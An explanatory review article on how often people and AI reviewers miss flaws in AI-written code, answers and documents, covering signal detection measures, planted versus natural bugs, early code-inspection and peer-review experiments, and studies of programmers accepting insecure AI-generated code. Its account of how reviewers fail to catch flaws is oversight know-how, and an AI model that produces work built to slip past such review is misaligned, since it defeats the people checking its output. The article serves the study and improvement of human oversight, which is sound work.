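# How often people miss flaws in AI-written code, answers, documents and plans: the experiments and what they predict

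## How missed flaws are counted

Reviewing AI output means judging whether it is good enough to use. People do this when they read code before adding it to a program, check an answer before acting on it, sign off on a drafted medical note or approve a plan before a machine carries it out. Often they cannot verify everything, and some of what they approve is wrong. A flaw is any error that should have led the reviewer to reject or correct the output; in code, it is also called a defect or a bug. Researchers measure how often people miss flaws, mostly by giving them output whose flaws the researchers already know.

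Most of the output comes from language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write prose or code on request. Some comes from agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, for instance by editing files and running code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers built small Python functions with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent delivered code with a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of them, about four in ten.

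Whether that is a poor result depends on how hard the defects were to find, how long people looked, and whether those who fixed more defects would also have "fixed" correct code. Anyone who relies on the approved code also needs to know how often the agent writes faulty code.

### What an experiment needs

An experiment on reviewing needs an output, a reviewer, a verdict, some limit on time, and a ground truth, which is the correct verdict as established independently of the reviewer. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) is a fairly clean example. It showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and asked whether the assertion fitted the function. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result and raises an error if it is not. The ground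 truth was a matter of logic, since an assertion counted as incorrect if at least one legitimate case made it raise an error. For example, one function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. Its faulty assertion looked plausible but kept duplicates, so it failed whenever a shared element occurred twice in the first list. Each participant judged ten items in a session of 45 to 60 minutes; in a pilot, people had begun to lose attention after ten.

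Ground truth is seldom that easy to establish. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested AI reviewers on 120 pairs of hardware designs, each with one correct and one buggy design, and used a simulation to decide which was which. Six of the "buggy" designs behaved exactly like their correct counterparts and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the misses in the set, although the reviewers who accepted them were right, so Mahmud removed them. When reviewers look for unfairness instead of inaccuracy, someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count errors, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

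### Flaws found, and outputs accepted

In some experiments, the reviewer points out flaws in a text and is scored on the share of known flaws found. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, AI systems read astrophysics papers containing 177 planted errors in all. In other experiments, such as Kaufman and Murali's, the reviewer accepts or rejects each output as a whole.

Nobody can say how many places in a long text a reviewer might have complained about without cause, so researchers count the unfounded complaints. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI asked raters whether a written critique of code had caught a known bug, and separately whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Longer critiques caught more of the known bugs but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks.

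Counting accept and reject decisions gives tidier numbers but hides the reasons for them. A reviewer can reject a flawed output for the wrong reason and still be credited with catching the flaw. When Mahmud audited 1,309 correct rejections by AI reviewers, the reviewers had named the real defect in 94% of them. But one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the buggy designs buggy and correctly explained what was wrong in only 41%.

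The miss rate is the share of flaws that reviewers do not find or, when they judge whole outputs, the share of flawed outputs they accept. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject or mark as flawed. Prevalence is the share of reviewed outputs that are flawed. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, so their false alarm rate was 26% and their miss rate was 51%, at a prevalence of 50%. They were about equally confident in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5.

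The papers' terms are inconsistent and easy to misread. Mahmud uses FAR to mean "false acceptance rate", which is a miss rate, while psychologists commonly use it to mean the false alarm rate, the opposite error. Other authors call accepted flaws "false positives".

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 100 outputs, 20 of which are flawed, with a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

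| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Correct | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 80 accepted outputs, 8 are flawed, or one in ten, compared with one in five before the review. The person gave the right verdict 84 times, only 4 more than if they had accepted every output.

With prevalence $p$, miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$, the general form is

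$$\text{flawed share of accepted outputs} = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The share of errors among approved outputs depends heavily on how many outputs were flawed to begin with. If half were flawed, the same reviewer would leave 31% errors among the approved ones; if one in twenty were, about 2%. Experimenters often make half of their items flawed because that gives them the most information per participant, so the resulting error share does not apply to an office where the AI is usually right. Kaufman and Murali's two rates imply that about 41% of the assertions their participants accepted were wrong. If one assertion in five had been wrong to begin with, the same rates would have reduced the errors only from 20% to about 15%.

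Even this conversion assumes that people miss the same share of flaws when flaws are rare. That is doubtful. In the fake-ID experiment in *You shall not pass*, for example, the prevalence of fake IDs changed how readily people raised an alarm.

### Discernment and suspicion

A person can get a low miss rate just by rejecting most outputs. Someone who rejects nine in ten at random will catch about 90% of the flaws without reading anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, measures the ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones separately from the tendency to reject outputs. Langer and colleagues proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI.

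The theory supposes that every output leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Flawed outputs leave a stronger one on average, but impressions vary, so that some flawed outputs look fine and some sound ones look odd. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a certain threshold, the criterion. If the impressions from flawed and from sound outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime":

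$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve: $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. For the invented reviewer, $z(0.6)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28, so d', the difference between them, is about 1.5. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer rejects flawed and sound outputs equally often.

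Now suppose that this reviewer starts to reject on weaker grounds but gets no better at telling good work from bad, so d' stays at 1.5. The detection rate can rise from 60% to 80% if the false alarm rate rises from 10% to about 24%. The reviewer then catches 16 of the 20 flaws instead of 12, but rejects 19 or 20 sound outputs instead of 8. Only about one in sixteen accepted outputs is flawed. This may well be worthwhile where a flaw does serious harm and redoing the work is easy.

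Mahmud's main test is a real example of this difference. The model GPT-4.1 accepted 1.8% of the buggy designs and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 0.9%, so their miss rates were similar. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, compared with 5.3% for Gemini. These rates give a d' of about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and about 4.0 for Gemini.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that the criterion can shift while detection stays the same. They had five AI models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The recommendations came with an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken, and the researchers varied its length. The models caught nearly every error regardless of the account, but in the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. Counting only the caught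 errors would have missed this change.

The theory can also help distinguish a real improvement from a change in bias. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), intelligence analysts got better at spotting AI-generated images after a training session with 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. Their d' rose by 0.36 while the criterion hardly moved, which suggests that they got better at telling the two kinds apart, and did not just learn from the uneven mix to answer "AI" more often.

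For Kaufman and Murali's programmers the formula gives a d' of about 0.6, which is not far above chance, and they leaned towards accepting. Such figures are rough because the bell curves are an assumption, a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no $z$ value and needs a correction, and pooling many people's verdicts blurs the differences between them. When only the detection rate is known, d' cannot be computed. The 28 defects out of 71 make a detection rate of 39%, which would correspond to a d' of about 1.4 if the programmers had needlessly altered one correct solution in twenty, and about 0.3 if they had altered three in ten.

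### Planted and natural flaws

Experimenters usually plant (or "seed") the flaws themselves so that they know what there is to find. The evidence is mixed on whether people and machines miss planted flaws as often as they miss flaws that AI systems produce unprompted.

Mahmud compared natural and planted bugs in the same 42 designs. Twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs, which language models had made while writing the designs, and 9 of 504 planted ones, which were single changes such as a swapped operator. Mahmud suggests, but did not test, that the natural bugs may have been harder to find because they sat inside code that a model had generated to look right. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap. AI code reviewers reached an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The F1 score combines the share of flaws found with the share of complaints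 that are justified.

McAleese and colleagues found the reverse. Their planted bugs were more severe on average than their natural ones, and harder for people to spot, because of how they collected each kind. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in AI-written code and check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs came from answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear fault, so a person had caught every one before the experiment began.

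That selection affects any collection of natural flaws. The benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) consists of bugs that people found and fixed in real projects. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs people had found before the code was added to the project, and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which are presumably even harder to catch.

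Planted flaws can look natural. For *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience tried to tell generated bugs from real ones and were right 55% of the time, little better than chance. But planted flaws that look natural can still be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. So no fixed correction applies to miss rates from planted flaws, because the right one depends on who planted them and with what instructions.

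### Why a reviewer lets a flaw through

A person may accept a flawed output because they lack the knowledge to see the flaw, lack the time, or do not make the effort. Dissanayake and colleagues heard all three reasons in interviews: one programmer understood what the code should return but not all of how it worked, another said that redoing the work independently would take too long, and a third felt that the stakes were too low to try harder. McAleese and colleagues compared AI critics with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They attributed the contractors' worse performance mostly to reviews that were too short, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

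Researchers use the term overreliance when reviewers accept something wrong that their own check could have shown to be wrong. The term does not fit reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise the flaw. More time or a stronger incentive may help against overreliance, but neither supplies that knowledge.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much effort alone can affect how many flawed documents a reviewer catches. An AI model checked short financial briefs with planted errors against company filings, and each lookup showed it one line of one statement. It caught none of the flawed briefs with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The model's knowledge was the same throughout, so every miss came from looking too little. To draw the same inference about people, an experiment needs to vary the reviewers' time, pay or expertise while keeping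 the flaws the same.

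## Reviewers and planted errors before AI: code inspection and peer review

Long before AI wrote any of the work under review, software engineers and journal editors were measuring how many flaws reviewers miss. They gave reviewers programs or manuscripts with known errors, varied the methods, experience or instructions, and counted what the reviewers reported. In the most detailed of the early experiments on code, people found about half of the defects in short programs. Other figures range from about a fifth to about four fifths, depending on the defect and how people worked.

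### A formal inspection, step by step

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a procedure that IBM had been using on its own software. A formal inspection has five steps and fixed roles, and the only purpose of its meeting is to find errors. The team usually has four members: the program's designer, the coder who turned the design into code, a tester, and a moderator who runs the process and preferably comes from an unrelated project.

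1. Overview. The team learns what the program is for and how it works. For code, Fagan considered this step unnecessary.
2. Preparation. Each member studies the documents alone in order to understand them. Members also look at which types of error recent inspections found most often, and at checklists of clues. One checklist for code asks, for example, whether the program tests the correct condition and whether each branch leads to the right place.
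3. Inspection. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others ask questions until someone recognises an error. The moderator notes its type and severity, and the team moves on without looking for a solution.
4. Rework. The designer or coder fixes every error in the moderator's report.
5. Follow-up. The moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

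Code inspection takes a lot of time. For operating-system code, Fagan recommended preparing at about 125 lines an hour and reading about 150 lines an hour in the meeting. At those rates, a team of four would spend close to 60 person-hours on a thousand lines, not including time to fix the errors. He also advised against sessions longer than two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that.

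Fagan judged inspections by their error detection efficiency, the share of a product's errors that an inspection finds. The total number of errors isn't known at the time of the inspection, so he waited for the remaining ones to turn up. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements, and three to five people inspected its design and code. They found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found eight more per thousand, and the acceptance test and first six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 38 of 46, or 82%. In one systems programming project, inspections caught about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

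These figures are probably too high, because they leave out errors that nobody has run into yet. They also come from projects that Fagan selected as illustrations, and he warned that IBM's results could not be considered representative. He also compared inspections with walk-throughs, a looser kind of group review led by the code's author. Inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing, but the two methods were used on different pieces of code.

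The Aetna teams also read much faster than Fagan recommended for operating systems. They prepared code at 709 lines an hour and inspected it at 539. The teams with the highest detection rate in his article were therefore also the fastest readers, presumably because their program was easier. Measuring how speed affects detection would require giving the same code to teams that read at different speeds.

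### About half the defects

Experiments with a fixed set of defects avoid some of these problems. In Myers (1978), *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 highly experienced data-processing professionals looked for errors in one small program using seven methods. Group inspection did as well as methods that involved running the program. The best methods, judged by errors found and cost, had two people test the program independently and then pool their findings. Results varied greatly from person to person, and different methods were better at finding different types of error.

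Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested 74 people, of whom 42 were students on an upper-level course and 32 were professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. They used four short programs with 34 defects in all. Nineteen of these were mistakes that the programmers had made while writing two of the programs, and the other two programs had a mixture of original and planted defects. Each participant examined three programs and used a different method on each:

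- Code readers never ran the program. They worked out what each small part did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification.
- Functional testers saw only the specification. They chose inputs on that basis, ran the program and looked for wrong results.
- Structural testers chose inputs that would make every statement in the code run at least once. Only afterwards did they see the specification and compare it with the results.

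On average, participants found 50% of the defects in a program, though single sessions ranged from none to all. The professionals did no better overall than the students in the first of the two courses, who found 55%, but did better than those in the second, who found 40%.

The share found depended heavily on the program. These are the professionals' averages:

| Program | Defects | Found on average | Share found |
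|---|---|---|---|
| List-handling routines | 7 | 5.2 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 9 | 4.2 | 47% |
| Database maintainer | 12 | 3.4 | 28% |

The professionals spent the most time on the database program, which was the longest at 365 lines, but they found fewer defects in it than in the list-handling routines, which were less than half as long. Reviewers may feel finished partly because they have found a handful of problems, but the programs also differed in kind, so the experiment can't confirm this. Either way, the miss rate on one program is a poor guide to the miss rate on another.

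The professionals were poor judges of how much they had missed. At the end of each session they estimated, on average, that they had found 75% of the defects. Code readers judged their own results best, with a correlation of 0.79 between the estimated and the actual share. Functional testers' estimates did not correlate with the share they had actually found.

Testers who ran the program also missed many defects. Their inputs made 68% of the defects visible in the output, and they noticed 70% of those. One defect was a spelling mistake in an error message, "word to long". Nearly three quarters of the testers who had that program got the message in their output and did not report it, though some may have thought it too trivial to mention.

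Among the professionals, code readers found the most defects, 5.1 per program compared with 4.5 for functional testers and 3.3 for structural testers. Readers also found more per hour, about 3.3 compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing, even though the professionals' main experience was in functional testing. Among the students, reading had no such advantage over functional testing.

Experience helped somewhat. The most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years in the job, found 5.0 defects per program, compared with 4.2 for the middle group and 3.9 for the juniors. Across all 74 people, those with more years in the job tended to find defects faster (a correlation of 0.41) and to find slightly more of them (0.22). People who spent longer on a program did not find more defects, but extra time may still help, because participants chose their own pace and those who were struggling may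 have taken longest.

### Reviewers who were looking for something else

Participants in these experiments knew that they were looking for defects of any kind. In everyday code review, people may have only some kinds in mind. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about security in code review, and found that most did not immediately mention security as something they focus on. In the browser project Chromium, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws, according to a count cited in an earlier experiment, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*

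That experiment measured how often reviewers notice security flaws unprompted. The researchers asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code that managed employees' holidays, and did not mention security. Each participant received one of two versions, and in both the program accepted input without a necessary check.

In one version, the program pasted user input straight into a database command, so an attacker could change the command by typing part of another one. This is SQL injection, a textbook vulnerability. In the other, the program accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. After the participants finished, the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

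| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it unprompted | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

(The article's text gives 18% for the unprompted reviewers of the unchecked quantity, but its own counts make it 21%.)

The two flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy, and the visible code was enough to find either. The difference was that reviewers knew what an SQL injection looks like. When asked how they had caught the injection, reviewers most often said that the flaw is common and easy to notice. Those who caught the unchecked quantity mostly credited a habit, such as always checking what users can enter.

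After the warning, nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked quantity did. Many in the first group had the knowledge but had not been using it. Most of the people who found a flaw on the second reading said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Among those who had missed the unchecked quantity, eight mistook an ordinary programming bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

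Braz and colleagues had no group that reviewed the code again without a warning, so some of the improvement may come from reading it twice. Every version of the code had a vulnerability, so the experiment doesn't show how often warned reviewers would flag sound code. The researchers also excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed the review, so the results come from people who took the task seriously.

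The experiment offers weak evidence on training. People who had taken security courses were more likely to find the SQL injection, but the courses were not randomly assigned. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants, courses no longer made a significant difference, while reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities when writing code did. Basili and Selby gave their professionals a four-hour tutorial on all the methods, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so their study cannot show what the tutorial contributed. Fagan was convinced from his own experience with inspections that people have to learn or be prompted to find errors.

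Reviewers can miss flaws even when their assignment is security. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) explicitly asked people to review web applications for security. The applications contained SQL injections, and Braz and colleagues summarise the detection rates as relatively low.

### Peer review of a flawed paper

Scientific journals have also tested their reviewers with deliberately flawed work. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, sent medical reviewers a paper with planted weaknesses. They randomly varied whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. One group did not know it was taking part in a study.

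Of the reviewers asked, 221 (53%) returned reports. On average, they commented on two of the weaknesses. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The BMJ, a medical journal, later randomly assigned its own reviewers to be identified to authors or to stay anonymous, and found no difference in review quality.

The odds of recommending rejection were about half as high for reviewers who did not know the authors' identities, although they noticed no fewer weaknesses. In signal detection terms, hiding the names may have changed the reviewers' criterion for recommending rejection without changing their ability to see flaws. The difference in recommendations may be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 means no difference.

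### Adding readers and dividing the work

One reader misses about half of the defects, and a second reader helps only by finding some that the first missed. If each finds half, and what one finds has no bearing on what the other finds, together they find 75%. If both find the same half, the second reader adds nothing. The pairs in Myers's experiment did well because their members worked separately and found partly different errors.

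Fagan thought a good moderator could get a team to achieve more than its members would separately, and in his experience reviewers found far fewer errors during preparation than in the meeting. Later measurements suggest that reviewers find most defects before they meet. The software engineer Lawrence Votta studied 50 design inspections in industry and found that only about 5% of the defects were first discovered in meetings. Watts Humphrey estimated the share at about 25%.

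Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. In Fagan's scheme, reviewers read the program beforehand to understand it and look for errors only when they meet. If they look for errors while preparing, fewer are left to find in the meeting.

Meetings are also hard to schedule. In the mid-1990s, a typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch could require roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants. By one estimate, inspections lengthened the work on one release from 60 weeks to 70.

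What reviewers are told to look for also affects how many faults they find. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, had graduate students inspect requirements specifications, documents that describe what a program must do. Some students read without a set method, some used a checklist, and some followed a scenario, a procedure for finding one particular class of fault. The students with scenarios found more faults, and, as in Votta's study, the meetings added little. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, say the usual methods are weak because both unguided reading and checklists leave reviewers to search unsystematically. Scenarios make it more likely that two readers will find different faults, though everyone may miss a fault that fits none of the scenarios.

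### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of all the flaws, so the person approving the work can only estimate how many are left. Fagan based this estimate on the share of errors that the team's inspections usually found. If that share is 50% and today's inspection found 10 errors, about 10 remain. The method works only if the share stays fairly constant, and Basili and Selby's results suggest that it may not, since it was 75% for one program and 28% for another.

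Two other methods get the detection rate from the review itself. In defect seeding, someone plants flaws before the review without telling the reviewers. Suppose there are 20 planted flaws, and the reviewers find 12 of them together with 18 real ones. They caught 60% of the planted flaws, so if they caught 60% of the real ones as well, there were 30 real flaws, of which 12 are left. With $S$ planted flaws, $s$ of them found, and $n$ real flaws found, the estimate is

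$$\hat N = n\,\frac{S}{s} = 18 \times \frac{20}{12} = 30$$

The estimate assumes that reviewers find planted and real flaws equally often, which seeding cannot test. If the planted flaws were easier to find and reviewers caught only 40% of the real ones, then there were 45 real flaws and 27 remain, more than twice the estimate. If the planted flaws were harder to find and reviewers caught 80% of the real ones, only four or five remain.

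A reviewer who finds 50% or 70% of such flaws in the long run can easily find 12 out of 20 by chance. The estimated number of remaining real flaws would be 18 at the 50% rate and about 8 at the 70% rate.

The 18 findings counted as real must actually be defects, and in a live project somebody has to decide which findings count. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) compared inspection methods on a commercial product while its developers were building it. According to CIO's *Rethinking software development, testing and inspection*, Porter ignored findings that nobody fixed, because they had no effect on the released code. This rule excludes many false alarms, but also any real defect that the developers chose not to fix.

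Capture-recapture needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark them and let them go, then see how many of the next catch have marks. In a review, two people read the same work independently. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second reader found 6 of the first reader's 12, or half, so the second reader's 10 flaws should be about half of all the flaws. This gives a total of 20. The two readers found 16 different flaws between them, so 4 are left. In general, if the readers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and have $m$ in common,

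$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

With such small numbers, the estimate is unreliable. If the two lists had shared five flaws instead of six, it would be 7 flaws left, and if they had shared seven, about 2.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes that all flaws are about equally easy to find and that the readers search independently. Suppose the work contains 10 obvious flaws, each of which a reader finds 80% of the time, and 30 subtle ones, each found 10% of the time. Each reader will find about 11 flaws, and they will have about 7 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then estimates a total of about 18 flaws, with about 3 still to be found. In fact there are 40, and about 25 are still to be found. The more the two readers' findings overlap, the more complete the review appears, even when they overlap because both readers missed the same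 kinds of flaws.

If the readers divide the work, the formula would instead greatly overestimate how many flaws remain, because two people following different scenarios would find few of the same ones.

Capture-recapture and seeding are both most likely to fail on the kind of flaw that Braz and colleagues planted in their second version, which about four in five reviewers missed. Two readers of that code would probably both have missed it, and capture-recapture cannot count a flaw that neither reader listed. Seeding would help only if whoever planted the flaws had thought of that kind.

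### Using the baseline for AI output

Some of these results probably do not depend on who wrote the work. A reviewer checking whether code runs correctly may overlook a security flaw in anyone's code, and Braz and colleagues' warning would be as likely to redirect that reviewer's attention whether a person or an AI wrote it. The professionals who thought they had found 75% of the defects when they had found half had not written the programs, and their mistake does not depend on the author being human.

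The detection rates are harder to apply to AI-written code because they depend on which flaws are present. Fagan's checklists came from records of errors made by an organisation's own programmers. About half of the errors found in the Aetna inspections were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. If a language model tends to make different mistakes, a checklist based on people's mistakes will direct reviewers' attention to the wrong places. Fagan's method was to inspect some representative code first, sort the errors by type and write the checklist from the results. This should work for AI-written code too, but the team would have to repeat it whenever the model changed enough to make different mistakes.

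Formal inspection also relies on the author being in the room. The coder explains the program aloud, and the team finds errors by questioning the explanation. When an AI system has written the code, the person who asked for it may not understand it well enough to explain it. A model can generate an explanation, but that explanation may describe what the code should do instead of what it does. Someone on the team can still take the reader's role and work through every branch, but at Fagan's recommended rates this takes nearly seven hours for a thousand lines, which a coding agent can produce in minutes.

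The reviewers in the early experiments also worked under good conditions for finding flaws. Basili and Selby's professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on each short program, had its specification, and had no task except finding its defects. People who ask an AI system for code usually want to use it and get on with their work, so they could well miss more than 50% of the defects even if these were no harder to find.

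## Programmers who accepted insecure code from an AI assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues randomly assigned 54 people to write code with or without an AI assistant. After excluding those who quit or failed a screening question, they had 47 participants, 33 with the assistant and 14 without. Two thirds of the 47 were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The assistant was a version of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Those with the assistant typed requests in a side window and could copy the replies into their answers. Both groups could search the web. They had up to two hours for six short tasks, which they knew were related to security. The researchers later dropped one task because its wording was too vague.

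### Results on the five tasks

Two raters graded each solution. The table leaves out partly secure solutions and those the raters could not judge, for instance because the code did not run.

| Task | Language | Fully secure, with assistant | Fully secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 7 of 33 | 6 of 14 | 17 of 33 | 2 of 14 |
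| Sign a message | Python | 1 of 33 | 3 of 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 4 of 33 | 4 of 14 | 24 of 33 | 7 of 14 |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 12 of 33 | 7 of 14 | 12 of 33 | 3 of 14 |
| Write a number with commas | C | 7 of 33 | 2 of 14 | 11 of 33 | 6 of 14 |

The assisted group had a smaller share of fully secure solutions on every task except the one in C. The gap in insecure solutions was widest for encryption, where assisted participants often used a trivial cipher, such as one that swaps each letter for another. In a subtler case, the assistant's code encrypted the message properly and computed a tag that would reveal tampering, but did not return the tag. The participant assumed the tag was not needed and submitted the code.

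In the signing task, the usual error was a weak source of random numbers, which came with the software library the assistant had chosen. One participant added a line the assistant had left out, wrote tests to check that signing worked, and submitted the code once it passed. The tests could not reveal the weakness, because signatures made with weak random numbers still work.

For the database task, Perry and colleagues write that 7% of the unassisted group left an opening for SQL injection, but their table of results shows 21%. Their p-value of 0.041 fits the 7% figure, and means that a gap this large between the assisted and unassisted groups would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the assistant made no difference. With 21%, the same test gives about 0.3, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

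### A check that lets people out of the folder

In the third task, participants had to write a function that opens a file at a given location but refuses any file outside a folder called "/safedir". One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens files, then added the restriction to the request. The assistant produced code that opens a file only if its location begins with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it.

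In a file location, ".." means "go up one folder". The location "/safedir/../private/salaries.txt" begins with "/safedir", so it passes the check, but it leads to a file outside the permitted folder. An attacker can also use a symbolic link, an entry inside the folder that points to a file somewhere else. A safe function works out where the location leads, then checks that the destination is inside the permitted folder.

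The faulty check looks right because it is almost a literal translation of the instruction. It also passes the obvious tests of opening a file inside the folder and refusing one outside it. It fails only when someone enters a location designed to get around it, which a programmer testing whether the code works has little reason to do. Participants who solved the task securely tended to know about the problem already or to come across it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched less.

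### How strong the evidence is

Perry and colleagues combined the tasks in a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a secure answer change with one factor while the others stay the same. The factors were having the assistant, having taken a security class, being a student, and years of programming. The coefficient for the assistant was −0.63, and since $e^{-0.63} \approx 0.53$, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without it. The standard error of 0.33 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 1.02 for that ratio, and the p-value is 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Never having taken a security class lowered the odds by about the same amount.

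In the regressions for each task, only encryption showed a clear effect (p = 0.018), and it did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing several tasks. Their claim that assisted participants were "significantly" less secure is based on separate tests of particular mistakes. The regression results also depend on how they classified partly secure answers. They counted these as secure in the encryption and folder tasks but as insecure in the signing task, because they considered the remaining weakness more severe there. If they had counted them as secure in all three, the signing task would have had no insecure answers.

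On every task, assisted participants were also more confident, on average, than the unassisted group that their answer was secure. Assisted participants who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 in the folder task. In the signing task the averages were 3.5 and 1.0, but the 1.0 is the rating of the only assisted participant who solved that task securely.

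Two of the researchers watched the screen recordings and noted whether the assistant, the web or the participant had contributed to each mistake. They then grouped together all mistakes in which the assistant had any part. These are the shares of assisted participants who made each mistake:

| Mistake | Assistant involved | Assistant not involved |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing ".." to escape the folder | 61% | 15% |
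| Allowing symbolic links to escape it | 73% | 15% |
| Weak random numbers in a signature | 48% | 15% |
| SQL injection | 30% | 6% |
| Writing past the end of a buffer (C) | 12% | 6% |

The assistant was involved in most of the mistakes, but the participant or the web may also have contributed to them. The recordings cannot show whether people would have made these mistakes without the assistant. Half of the unassisted group also wrote an insecure folder check.

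### Who got safer code from the assistant

Perry and colleagues found that 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from the most similar code the assistant had produced. Some of these participants may have ignored the assistant and written the code themselves, so this does not show that editing made the code safe. In the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for the others.

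Perry and colleagues also found that requests led to secure code more often when they specified the task, supplied a function declaration (the line that names a function and its inputs), or asked for small helper functions. People who repeatedly used the assistant's last reply as their next request often ended up with insecure code. People who changed the assistant's temperature, which controls how varied its replies are, did better on most tasks. In the encryption task, 20% of them wrote insecure code, compared with 70% of those who left the setting alone.

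None of these habits were assigned at random, and someone who rewrites requests and tries out settings may simply be a better programmer. Only 1% of requests mentioned security, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people ask for secure code.

### An experiment that found little added harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C. Half the students had an AI assistant, a smaller Codex model that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Three of the researchers read all the submissions without knowing who had the assistant, and recorded the security bugs they found.

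The study tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe bugs per line of code was at most 10% higher than the other group's. For functions that compiled, meaning the computer could translate them into a runnable program, the result was significant (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the tests, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line, but slightly more per compiling function (2.21 compared with 2.09). It also completed more functions, so its working code contained 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290.

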